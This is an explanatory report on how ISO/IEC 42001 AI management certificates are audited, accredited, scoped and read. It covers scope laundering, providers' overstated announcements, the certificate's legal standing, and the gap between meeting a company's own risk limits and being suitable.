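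The auditors recommend a result, but someone who did not take part in the audit has to make the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 allows the certifier to split this work between one person who reviews the report and has the same AI competence as the auditors, and another who makes the decision and may have only general knowledge. Separating these roles is a sensible guard against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or has skipped a step. It is much less useful against a fault the auditors never noticed, because the reviewer works from their report. If the certifier refuses the certificate, the company can appeal, and a third group of people must handle the appeal.

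### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate lasts for up to three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the renewal year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. A surveillance audit may cover only part of the management system, but it always includes the company's internal audits and management review, its response to earlier nonconformities, its handling of complaints, any changes, and its use of the certificate in advertising. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certifier may continue the certificate without a new decision by someone outside the audit team.

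A year is a long interval for a product whose underlying model may change several times in that period. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certified company to report important changes without delay, such as a new owner, new key managers or major changes to its processes. Its examples don't include a new version of a language model, so the refund company might not think to report one.

When an AI system is high-risk or has a sensitive purpose, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier and the client to agree on additional surveillance, according to JSA. They can also agree on parameters that show when the system has changed. For a medical system, this might be the rate of missed diagnoses. If a parameter changes, the certifier must consider whether to review the system further. This is the closest the audit rules come to continuous oversight, but the company still supplies the numbers, and an ordinary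 shopping assistant might not be covered by these rules.

Certifiers can also make short-notice or unannounced visits, for example after a complaint. Routine visits take place on dates agreed with the company.

A certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if the company does not allow audits on schedule. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the company does not fix the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

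Renewal requires another audit of the whole system, in which the auditors also consider how it has performed since the last full audit. Before the old certificate expires, they must finish the audit and verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. A company that misses this deadline has six months to complete the outstanding work; otherwise, it must repeat at least stage 2.

### Who checks the certifier

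A certifier could ignore many of these rules without its clients noticing, and some clients might welcome a shorter audit. Accreditation bodies exist to catch this, and they check certifiers in much the same way that certifiers check their clients.

Accreditation bodies begin by reviewing the certifier's documents. On NABCB's form, the certifier notes where its procedures address each clause, and an assessor marks whether they comply. Assessors then visit the certifier's office, where they can read the client files. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to keep its audit reports, its reasons for the audit time it allowed, its decisions and evidence of its auditors' competence. An assessor who suspects that an audit was too short can redo the audit time calculation. Sensiba reports that before accrediting it, ANAB examined its certification policies and procedures and how it carried them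 out.

Assessors also watch real audits, a practice called witnessing. A company that wants an accredited certificate must allow this. Witnessing is the only one of these checks in which assessors see an auditor at work, asking questions and deciding which files to open. Its weaknesses are that the auditor knows the assessor is there and that the accreditation body can attend only a few of a certifier's audits.

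#### What auditors have to know

ISO/IEC 42006 requires an auditor to have an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also have completed 24 hours of training and have recent experience of auditing management systems, with at least ten audit days or three audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias, impact assessment and the client's industry. It can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert may not act as an auditor.

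One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement, and the standard doesn't say what kind of work counts. A lead auditor must normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced colleague. Few people could have done so when the standard came out, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits count instead. That wording allows a team, until the end of 2027, to have a leader whose audit experience comes entirely from another field.

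#### The ban on consulting

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to offer consultancy on management systems, because they would then be certifying their own work. The ban also covers companies the certifier controls. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Nor may it carry out their internal audits, even if these are called "inspections" or "assessments". A person who has advised a client should normally wait two years before taking part in its certification.

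Certifiers may give public training courses if they teach only generic, publicly available material. They may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper for companies that hire a particular consultancy. They also may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, though they can hire individual auditors on contract. These rules separate auditing from advising, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

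#### Suspension and recognition abroad

Accreditation bodies can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation, either entirely or for a single standard, because of late paperwork as well as bad audits. UKAS, the British accreditation body, warns certifiers in its timetable for a new edition of the anti-bribery standard that missing a deadline may put their accreditation in that field at risk.

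Most countries have their own accreditation body, so a buyer in Germany may have to judge a certificate that rests on an American accreditation. Under international agreements meant to solve this problem, accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to accept the results of one another's certifiers. The IAF ran the agreement for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which replaced both, announced its own recognition arrangement on its first day. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

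ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains that the old IAF and ILAC marks remain valid during the changeover, which ANAB expects to end on 1 January 2029 or later. An IAF mark on a certificate issued in 2026 is therefore no cause for suspicion. However, mutual recognition may be less complete in practice than on paper. BSI obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies, although under mutual recognition one should have been enough. Perhaps some of its clients prefer a mark they know.

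### Certificates from before ISO/IEC 42006

The first accreditations came well before the AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006. ANSI, the American standards institute to which ANAB belongs, says ANAB's ISO/IEC 42001 programme began in January 2024. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited under that programme. BSI (2024) announced its accreditation from the Dutch body on 9 December. Anthropic announced its certificate from Schellman in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared.

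Those early certificates were accredited, but under more general rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required competent auditors, enough audit time, a two-stage audit and a separate certification decision. Each certifier decided what competence in AI meant and how many days an AI audit needed, subject to its accreditation body's approval. A buyer therefore can't assume that an audit from 2024 met the minimum times and qualifications that ISO/IEC 42006 introduced. Some early audits may have met them, because drafts of the new standard were in circulation and a careful certifier could have followed them.

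The clearest account of the changeover comes from Canada. SCC began its trial before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, using drafts to audit management systems and review AI products. According to Sartoretto, the trial led SCC to tighten its expectations about evidence and clarify what auditors should know. SCC then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, against the draft of ISO/IEC 42006. MHM had to start moving to the final version once it was published, and SCC now assesses all new applicants against it.

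ANAB now lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025 among its requirements for these certifiers, along with a rule of its own. Accreditation bodies usually give existing certifiers time to adapt. When the equivalent standard for information security changed in March 2024, ANSI announced that certifiers had 24 months to switch and that ANAB would use the new text for all first assessments within about a year. Counting 24 months from July 2025 gives the end of July 2027, but this is only a comparison, not ANAB's deadline for ISO/IEC 42006. Buyers should ask the certifier which rules governed a particular audit.

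The three-year cycle slows the change further. If Anthropic's cycle began around the time of its announcement, its first renewal is due around the start of 2028. Until then, the routine visits are surveillance audits, which take about a third as long as a full audit. So early certificate holders may go years before anyone audits their whole system under the AI-specific rules.

### Checking a certificate

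An unaccredited certificate may come from an excellent firm. A-LIGN, another certifier, was not yet accredited when it issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to the AI video company Synthesia. When ANAB later accredited A-LIGN, the firm announced that Synthesia and its other clients would now have accredited certification.

Without accreditation, nobody independent has checked the certifier's competence, the length of its audits or its insurance. Nobody enforces the ban on consulting either, so the same firm could write a company's AI policy and then certify it. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warns against cheap unaccredited offers. He sells the accredited alternative, but he is right that the independent check is missing.

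A buyer can check a certificate using the certifier's name and the certificate number. Some certifiers have a public directory, such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, that can be searched by company name, certificate number or standard. If there is no directory, the buyer can write to the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to disclose on request whether a certificate is valid, its scope, and the client's name and location, except in rare cases such as a security risk.

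The buyer should then look up the certifier with the accreditation body it names and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier may be accredited for information security but not for AI. The date of accreditation also matters. UKAS describes BSI as the first certifier it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and ITWeb published BSI's announcement, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), on 25 November 2025. Anyone who claimed to have a UKAS-accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that summer was mistaken or dishonest.

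The public sources have large gaps. Certifiers have to answer questions about a certificate's status, but they don't have to publish a list. A directory of valid certificates doesn't show which companies have lost theirs. When someone complains about a certified company, the certifier, the company and the complainant decide together how much to make public. No register lists the companies that applied and failed, or those that gave up after stage 1. Without those records, an outsider can't work out how often careless providers fail, and so can't tell how much a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence in a provider.

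## What a certificate covers and what it counts for

A buyer who has confirmed that a certificate is genuine still has to check whether it covers the product on offer. That information is usually on the certificate itself but not on a badge.

### Reading the certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 specifies what a certificate must contain. Slides from IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, list the requirements, starting with the client's name and location, or the headquarters and all the sites in scope, and the date on which the certifier granted, changed or renewed the certification. The scope must cover the activities, products and services at each site "without being misleading or ambiguous". *Question 37.15 Certification documents (8.2 of ISO 17021-1)* (2019), an answer from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, quotes that wording.

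Google's published ISO 9001 certificate is a good one to practise on. It covers quality management, not AI, but the same rules apply. EY CertifyPoint (2026), an Amsterdam company that uses the Ernst & Young name, issued it.

The certificate holder is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. A corporate group may contain hundreds of companies, and a certificate for one does not cover the others. BSI likewise does not let a certified client pass the BSI mark on to other companies in its group. The buyer should compare the name on the certificate with the name on the contract.

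Next come the standard and its edition, ISO 9001:2015. On an AI certificate this line should read ISO/IEC 42001:2023.

EY CertifyPoint first certified Google on 11 June 2021, issued the current certificate on 5 June 2024 and re-issued it on 29 July 2026. The certificate expires on 10 June 2027, less than eleven months after the re-issue. A buyer who mistook the re-issue for a renewal might expect it to run until 2029.

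The scope, given on the second page, is "limited to the software development, deployment, and customer support processes for Enterprise Customers" of two product areas, Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. Someone who uses a free Google account is not an enterprise customer. Two further documents, called extracts, list the individual products and locations, and the certificate also refers to an internal Google manual for the limits of the quality management system. A buyer with only the two-page certificate therefore can't tell whether it covers a particular Google Cloud product.

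Unlike ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 require a Statement of Applicability. EY CertifyPoint (2025) cites the Statement dated 3 January 2025 on its information-security certificate for Google's advertising business. Companies revise these Statements, so a buyer who obtains a later version may be reading about controls that the auditors never saw.

The accreditation mark shows which national body accredited the certifier. For example, on a certificate for hosting French health data, EY CertifyPoint gives its accreditation number from Cofrac, the French accreditation body. That certificate is valid only with a separate ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so the buyer has two expiry dates to check.

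### What the AI providers' certificates cover

ServiceNow, which sells software for running office workflows, has published one of the most precise scope statements for ISO/IEC 42001. It appears in a footnote to *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, an announcement by the company's general counsel (Elmer, 2025). The scope is "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools built on ServiceNow's own models and those of other companies. It covers ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider" and cites version 1.0 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

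The roles limit the scope as much as the products do. ServiceNow did not list the role of AI user, so a job applicant could not assume that the certificate covers AI the company might use in its own hiring. The scope also refers to other companies' models, but the auditors looked at how ServiceNow manages its use of those models, not how their developers trained them.

Other providers describe their scopes more briefly. The descriptions below come from Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's *Security & privacy*. The description for IBM comes from Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

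| Provider | Scope of ISO/IEC 42001, as the provider describes it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Announced November 2024 |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024 |
| Anthropic | "our AI management system" | Announced January 2025 |
| ServiceNow | The AI management system supporting ServiceNow AI, as producer and provider | Announced December 2025 |
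| IBM | The AI management system of the Granite language models | Undated |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Undated |
| OpenAI | "consumer and business AI products and models", as producer and provider | Undated |

IBM's certificate covers only the Granite family of models. It doesn't cover IBM's other AI products, or a bank's chatbot that runs on Granite. The narrow scope may also help explain the speed of the audit. Gauthier and Leist report that it took under three months and ended with no nonconformities.

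The scope of Microsoft's certificate includes the OpenAI models it offers through Azure. The same model can therefore fall under two companies' management systems, OpenAI's for its development and Microsoft's for its hosting. If a third company builds a product on the model, neither system covers that company's work.

Anthropic's announcement of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not name any products. An Anthropic help page lists the standard among the company's credentials, but it covers commercial products such as Claude for Work and the programming interface, and refers readers elsewhere for the consumer plans. This does not prove that the consumer plans are outside the certificate's scope. In the public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the legal entity and the standard but no scope. The listing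 is dated 21 October 2025, nine months after Anthropic announced the certificate, so a buyer should not take a register's date for the date of issue. A buyer can check the certificate itself for the scope, in Anthropic's Trust Center.

#### OpenAI, product by product

Coverage can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated on 28 July, lists which of eight business products are covered by a SOC 2 report, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. Six of the products have all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, have two each. A small firm that buys ChatGPT Business because "OpenAI is certified" may not get a credential that a larger customer gets with ChatGPT Enterprise. The list does not include the free and personal versions of ChatGPT.

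OpenAI's own pages differ on which products its two ISO certificates cover. The security page lists the programming interface, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The July table adds Codex, the company's coding assistant, and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and teachers. OpenAI may have widened the scope without updating the security page, or it may regard some of the added products as variants of the three listed there.

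The July table covers only security and privacy, so its lack of a column for ISO/IEC 42001 isn't evidence that OpenAI has no certificate. OpenAI displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified" on its security page, and Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), also counts the company among the holders. But beside the badge, OpenAI writes that it "maintains" certifications for security and privacy, whereas for AI it "maintains an ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AI Management System", which a company can do without hiring an auditor.

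The badge is the stronger claim, and OpenAI probably holds a certificate. The page does not give the certifier, the accreditation body or the expiry date, and the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one. A customer who needs the certificate for a contract should ask for a copy.

### What the certifier disclaims

In the small print of Google's ISO 9001 certificate, EY CertifyPoint says that it worked from samples, so the certificate is not meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". The certificate also does not release Google from any legal obligation and "does not authorize the labelling of products or services".

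A certificate does not assure a provider's performance, which is surprising because many customers would take that to be its whole purpose. EY CertifyPoint, for example, attests that Google's quality management system meets the requirements of ISO 9001. That certificate may still have been correct if Google's software fails or its support staff take a week to answer.

Certifiers do not all use this wording, and EY CertifyPoint does not always use all of it. On another of Google's certificates, for energy management in Dublin, EY CertifyPoint (2026) included the sentences on performance and legal obligations but not the one on labelling. Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have different small print. Google's page on the standard does not name the certifier, and it directs customers to the CertSearch database or to its sales staff for the certificate. The limits apply even if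 a certificate does not mention them, because an AI audit also relies on samples and ISO/IEC 17021-1 restricts product labels.

### Marks on products

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must not let clients put a management-system mark on a product, on packaging that consumers see, or anywhere else that might suggest the product conforms to a standard. Citation ISO Certification's *CIC Certification Representation Policy* (2023), a British certifier's rules for its clients, repeats the ban almost word for word. An earlier edition of the standard, which Sidney Vianna quotes in the forum thread *CB Registration Marks*, counts laboratory test reports as products for this purpose. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should not put its ISO/IEC 42001 mark on a report of a model's test results, because readers could take the mark as approval of the results.

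European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) allows a company to mention its certification in a statement on packaging such as a tomato tin or a milk bottle, provided that the statement refers to the management system and not to the product. It does not allow the certification mark there. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines packaging as whatever can be removed without damaging the product, and treats an identification plate as part of the product.

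These definitions suit packaged goods better than software. A badge inside a chatbot's window is much like an identification plate, while a page of documentation is closer to a leaflet in the box. Certifiers have had to work out rules for the cases in between. Bureau Veritas lets clients show a mark on a web page that features a product from a certified site, but may require an added statement about the product. BSI accepts its mark on some things that customers see but that are not themselves the product, such as credit cards.

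#### How providers announce their certificates

BSI also tells clients who mention their certification in text to make clear that it covers the management system and not the product. Many AI companies' announcements would not meet this requirement. IBM's correctly describes a certificate for the "AI Management System (AIMS)" of its Granite models, but an IBM vice-president later calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar". The standard is for management systems, so a model cannot meet it. Microsoft writes of customers "leveraging certified AI services". In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) goes further, assuring customers that Google's AI services meet industry standards on quality, safety and ethics, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no quality or safety level for services.

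Some companies leave the management system out of the claim and describe a product as certified. Red Hat announced that OpenShift AI had "achieved ISO 42001 certification". Sendbird used the headline "Sendbird AI agent is ISO 42001 certified", though the text below it correctly gives the company as the holder. Salesforce made the same mistake with Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI, and also called the certification "accreditation", which is the term for the formal recognition of certification bodies.

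In the main text of ServiceNow's announcement, Elmer writes that the certification validates that "ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". A footnote on the same page accurately limits the certification to the management system, but more people will read the main text.

It is less clear whether such announcements break the rules. The ban on product marks applies to the certifier's mark, which a press release might not include. But certifiers must also forbid clients to make misleading statements about their certification, and a headline that calls an AI agent certified seems misleading. The certifier has to enforce this rule against its own customer. Intertek, another certifier, requires its auditors to check at every visit how clients use their certificates and marks, and to report any infringements.

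### Scope laundering

A headline claim that is true within its scope can still mislead if someone presents or reads it as covering everything the reader cares about. One name for this is scope laundering, and it can happen without anyone lying.

Suppose a shoe retailer wants to buy the refund assistant described earlier and asks for evidence that it is safe. The refund company sends its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and the certificate of the firm that developed the underlying language model. All three are genuine, and the retailer's purchasing officer files them under "AI safety" and approves the contract. But the retailer needs to know how often the assistant will give its shoppers wrong advice under its own returns policy, and none of the documents contains that figure. The refund company's certificate covers its management, the SOC 2 report covers its security and privacy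 controls, and the developer's certificate covers how the developer manages the model, which the refund company has since built into a different product.

A buyer under time pressure is tempted to rely on evidence about how a company is organised, which is fairly easy to get, in place of evidence about a particular product in a particular shop, which is expensive and may not exist yet. But the language-model developer could have managed its own work perfectly and the refund assistant could still have quoted an out-of-date returns policy.

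#### Putting the Statement of Applicability on the certificate

One proposal for making certificates harder to misread predates ISO/IEC 42001. In *SECure*, Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley (2020) designed a certificate for the social and environmental effects of AI systems. They noted that companies share certification marks widely but the Statement of Applicability is hard to obtain, so they proposed making the Statement part of the certificate. They also wanted ordinary people to be able to understand the certificate, and they wanted it to expire quickly because an AI system may soon differ from the version the assessor saw.

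Gupta and colleagues expect the Statement to show which parts of a system the assessor covered. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would identify only the controls, while the scope identifies the products and activities. A retailer needs both documents, because it could learn from the scope that the refund assistant is covered and still not know that the company had excluded, say, the control on event logs.

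Under current practice for ISO 9001, a company may treat some requirements as not applicable. When asked whether the certificate should list them, European Accreditation said no. The certifier records the reasons in the client's file, and the certificate counts as a full ISO 9001 certificate. This is fair to the company, which has met every requirement that applies to it, but it doesn't help a buyer who would have disagreed about what applies.

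Companies might object that publishing their Statement of Applicability would show attackers which safeguards are missing. This worry is reasonable for information security but weaker for ISO/IEC 42001, whose controls concern matters such as impact assessments and channels for reporting harm. A list of included and excluded controls would also reveal much less than the full document with its reasons. OpenAI already lists an "ISO SoA" among the documents on its Trust Portal, so providers can evidently share these statements with customers in some form.

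The shorter lifespan would be costly. The refund company's first audit takes 8.5 auditor-days, and two surveillance audits at a third of that bring the total before its first renewal to about 14. If the certificate lasted only three months, and each renewal took two-thirds of the initial time, the same three years would require

*8.5 + 11 × (2/3 × 8.5) ≈ 71 auditor-days.*

Gupta and colleagues saw this difficulty and proposed automating as much of the process as possible. Software could check every week that event logs exist or that someone has reviewed a sample of answers, but it would be much less useful for judging whether an impact assessment was honest. A cheaper option would be to keep the three-year certificate and print on it which version of each product the auditors saw, so that buyers could at least see how much the product had changed since.

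### What the certificate counts for in law

In the European Union, following a standard can give a company a presumption of conformity. Authorities then presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must show why. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, only harmonised standards have this effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, and it gives the presumption only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

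ISO/IEC 42001 does not have that status under the AI Act. The European standards bodies approved its text in March 2026, but adopting an international standard is separate from the Commission recognising it for a particular law.

According to Bologa, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the general management of AI, whereas the European standards address specific legal duties of providers of high-risk systems. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applications sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI Act requires it to meet standards on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight even if its own risk assessment doesn't call for them. An auditor could therefore correctly certify the company's management system even though its software doesn't comply with the Act.

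In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard designed for the AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. At the time of Bologa's article the Commission had not yet recognised it, so it gave no presumption either. Once the Commission does, the presumption will apply only to the duties the standard covers, and a provider will have to show in other ways that it meets the rest. A company will gain the presumption by following this standard, not by holding a certificate for a different one.

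The EU has postponed some of the Act's most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. Bologa expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, to satisfy customers around the world, and the European standard, to comply with the law. The two overlap, so work on one should help with the other, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. Its best-known AI framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and has no official certificate. Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as standards for judging whether a company that uses high-risk AI has a reasonable programme for managing the risks. That made conformity useful evidence, but it did not make certification compulsory. Legislators then postponed the law's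 start from February to June 2026 and kept debating a replacement, so a company should check whether the clause is still in force before relying on it.

### What it counts for in purchasing

For now the certificate matters more in sales than in law. Bologa describes it as valuable for nervous corporate customers because it is evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a provider manages AI. Some large buyers require it. Under its supplier security and privacy programme, Microsoft has required ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some of the suppliers that provide it with AI. Microsoft revises those requirements from time to time, so a supplier should check the current edition before paying for an audit.

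Sellers also say the certificate helps customers with their own compliance. Microsoft tells customers that they can speed up compliance by "inheriting governance controls" from certified services. This is partly true, because a company building its own AI management system has to control its suppliers, and a supplier's certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has done part of that work. But the certificate doesn't cover how the customer uses the service. A hospital that connects a certified AI service to patient records has created a new system with new risks, and it has to assess those risks itself.

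A buyer that wants to rely on a certificate can write terms about it into the contract. The shoe retailer could require the refund company to keep the refund assistant within the certificate's scope for the whole contract term and to supply the current Statement of Applicability. It could also require notice within a few days if the certifier suspends the certificate or narrows its scope. If the contract runs for three years and the certificate expires in ten months, the retailer should also specify what happens if the company doesn't renew it.

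## Whether certification shows that practices are suitable

A clinic that requires a supplier's certificate in its contract may still not know whether the supplier's practices are suitable, meaning fit for their purpose and circumstances. An auditor can confirm a great deal about a company without determining this.

### Four claims about one practice

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' medical questions, and it tests every new version before release. Someone could make four claims about this testing:

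- The company has written down how to do it.
- Staff do it that way.
- It achieves the company's own objective, which is to keep dangerous answers below a limit the company has set.
- The limit and the test are good enough for a product that could get somebody killed.

Each of these claims can be true when the next is false. Some companies have an excellent procedure that nobody uses. Others follow their testing procedure but miss their limit every time, or meet a limit that is far too loose. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit supports some of the four claims much more strongly than others.

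| Claim | What the auditors do | Support from a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The company has written the practice down | Read the documents | Strong |
| Staff follow it | Interview and observe staff, and sample the records | Good, within the limits of a sample |
| It achieves the company's objectives | Examine the company's results and how it measured them | Moderate, because the company does the measuring |
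| The objectives and methods are good enough for the danger | Check whether the company's reasoning about risk is complete and consistent | Weak and indirect |

The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 42001 makes it easy to confuse the last two claims. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". By this definition, a company that carries out a bad plan well is effective. The standard also uses the words "suitability" and "adequacy", but its list of definitions includes neither.

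### The strong reading

People who believe that certification shows suitability can cite the certifiers' own rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015). According to its introduction, certification independently demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, "is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives" and "is effectively implemented". By that description, a company that only kept its paperwork tidy would not pass. The binding rules later in the document also require every audit report to include a statement on the system's effectiveness, with evidence of its capability to meet "expected outcomes".

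Auditors can also reject a risk assessment that ignores the company's circumstances. ISO/IEC 42006, which NABCB reproduces in its form for certifiers, requires the certifier to ensure that the client's risk assessment and risk treatment adequately reflect the client's activities. If the chatbot company had copied a risk assessment written for a shopping assistant, with late parcels as the worst outcome, the auditors should reject it.

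Auditors should also be able to recognise less obvious gaps, because they need to know the client's industry, including its risks, codes of conduct and good practice on trustworthy AI. For example, an auditor who knows how clinics handle chest pain will notice if the company never tested questions about it. Auditors would hardly need this knowledge if their only job was to compare records with procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier is also to assess some of the client's processes "for suitability" during stage 1, but only those that deal with regional and regulatory differences.

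Together, these rules make a badly unsuitable practice hard to hide. Auditors look at each step of the company's reasoning, from who could be hurt to the manager's acceptance of the remaining risk. They will probably catch a company that has never thought about heart attacks, and a manager may hesitate to sign off in writing on how many dangerous answers the company will tolerate.

### The weak reading

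The sentence that supports the strong reading also limits it, because certification demonstrates that a system can achieve *its stated* policy and objectives. The company writes that policy and, as a note in ISO/IEC 42001 confirms, sets its own AI objectives. Annex B advises the company to base the policy partly on the danger its AI systems pose and their effect on other people, but also on "the amount of risk the organization is willing to pursue or retain". A company willing to take large risks can therefore write a policy that allows them.

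"Capable of achieving", the phrase in the introduction, is also weaker than "achieves". Under ISO/IEC's rules for planning an audit, auditors determine whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its specified objectives. ISO/IEC 42006 goes further and has auditors determine that the client has achieved them, but they are still the client's objectives.

The standard requires top management to judge suitability by reviewing the management system at planned intervals to ensure its "continuing suitability, adequacy and effectiveness". The word "continuing" presupposes that the system was suitable to begin with. Auditors check that the review took place, covered the required subjects and led to decisions. If they think the managers came to the wrong conclusion, they need some other requirement to cite, because a nonconformity has to refer to a specific one.

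There are good reasons to have a provider's managers judge whether its practices are suitable. They know the product far better than auditors who visit for a week or two, and they can change it. But they also earn money from releasing it, and the people who bear the risk have no part in the decision.

The two readings are about different failures. Auditors can reject flawed reasoning, such as reasoning that omits a harm or relies on a test that does not measure what the company says it measures. They have much less power to reject reasoning that is complete, honest and well documented but leads to a risk tolerance that most patients would find appalling.

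### One medical chatbot with two limits

Suppose two companies license the same medical chatbot, add their own safeguards and sell it to clinics. Each version answers 200,000 questions a month. Both companies call an answer dangerous if following it could seriously harm a patient, such as telling someone with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning. The figures are invented.

The lax provider tolerates one dangerous answer in 100, and the strict provider one in 100,000. Their limits allow

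*200,000 ÷ 100 = 2,000 dangerous answers a month for the lax provider, and*

*200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2 for the strict provider.*

Both providers meet their own objectives. The lax provider tests 5,000 answers and finds 30 dangerous ones, or 0.6%. At that rate, it would give about 1,200 dangerous answers a month in use, which is within its limit. The strict provider tests 300,000 answers and finds no dangerous ones.

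#### What an auditor could raise

An auditor alarmed by the lax provider's limit could challenge it in several ways, starting with the impact assessment. If the assessment describes the harm from a wrong answer as "inconvenience", it does not meet clause 6's requirement to determine the consequences for individuals, and the auditor can record a nonconformity.

The auditor can also ask whether the person who chose the limit was competent to do so. If a sales manager picked 1% and nobody with medical training looked at it, that is probably a nonconformity too.

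A law or contract may also give the auditor a requirement to cite, for example if a clinic's contract sets a ceiling of one in 10,000 and the company ignored it. Without one, the auditor may have no outside standard to compare the company's limit with.

Suppose the company's policy promises that "patient safety comes before everything". That promise is hard to reconcile with a limit that allows 2,000 dangerous answers a month, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell a client about any inconsistency between its policy, objectives and targets. But the company decides how to resolve the inconsistency, and it could tighten the limit or soften the promise.

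Under one rule, if the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, for instance to safety, the lead auditor must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. They may then change or end the audit. An auditor could reasonably invoke this rule in response to 1,200 dangerous answers a month. But the rule gives the auditor no power over the chatbot, which the company could go on selling. The certifier's duty of confidentiality also prevents it from warning the clinics without the company's consent, unless the law or the certification rules require disclosure.

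#### Why both might still get a certificate

Suppose the lax provider takes all this seriously. It rewrites the impact assessment to state that a wrong answer could kill a patient. It hires a doctor, who reviews the limit and records a reason for keeping it: many patients wait weeks for an appointment, and for them a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 may be better than no advice. The provider also changes the slogan in its policy, and its director signs off on the remaining risk.

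After that, it is difficult to say which requirement the company fails to meet. An auditor could argue that the treatment of the risk is not "appropriate", a word ISO/IEC 42001 uses, and some auditors would. The company would reply that it had followed the required process and the standard contains no limit of its own. Auditors are not allowed to propose a better limit. If the two sides could not agree, the lead auditor would have to record the disagreement and the certifier would decide. A cautious certifier might refuse the certificate, and the company could then appeal. Another might accept the company's reasons and issue it, perhaps noting the limit as an opportunity for improvement, which the company is free to ignore.

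If both companies pass, their certificates will look alike, because neither limit appears on them. Their Statements of Applicability may also match, since both companies apply a control on testing.

#### The stricter limit is harder to defend in an audit

The strict provider could have more trouble with the auditors. If a test of *n* answers finds no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for an auditor's sample of records.

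The company therefore needs about 300,000 test answers, none of them dangerous, to support a limit of one in 100,000. If it had tested only 5,000, as the lax provider did, and found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,700. An auditor could object that such a test does not give the "valid results" the standard requires. A test of 5,000 is ample for the lax provider's own limit.

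An audit against a company's own objectives is easier to pass when those objectives are modest. A company with a safer product could therefore get a nonconformity for weak evidence, while a company with a more dangerous product gets none. Companies that plan to be certified have a reason to promise less, unless customers ask to see what they promised.

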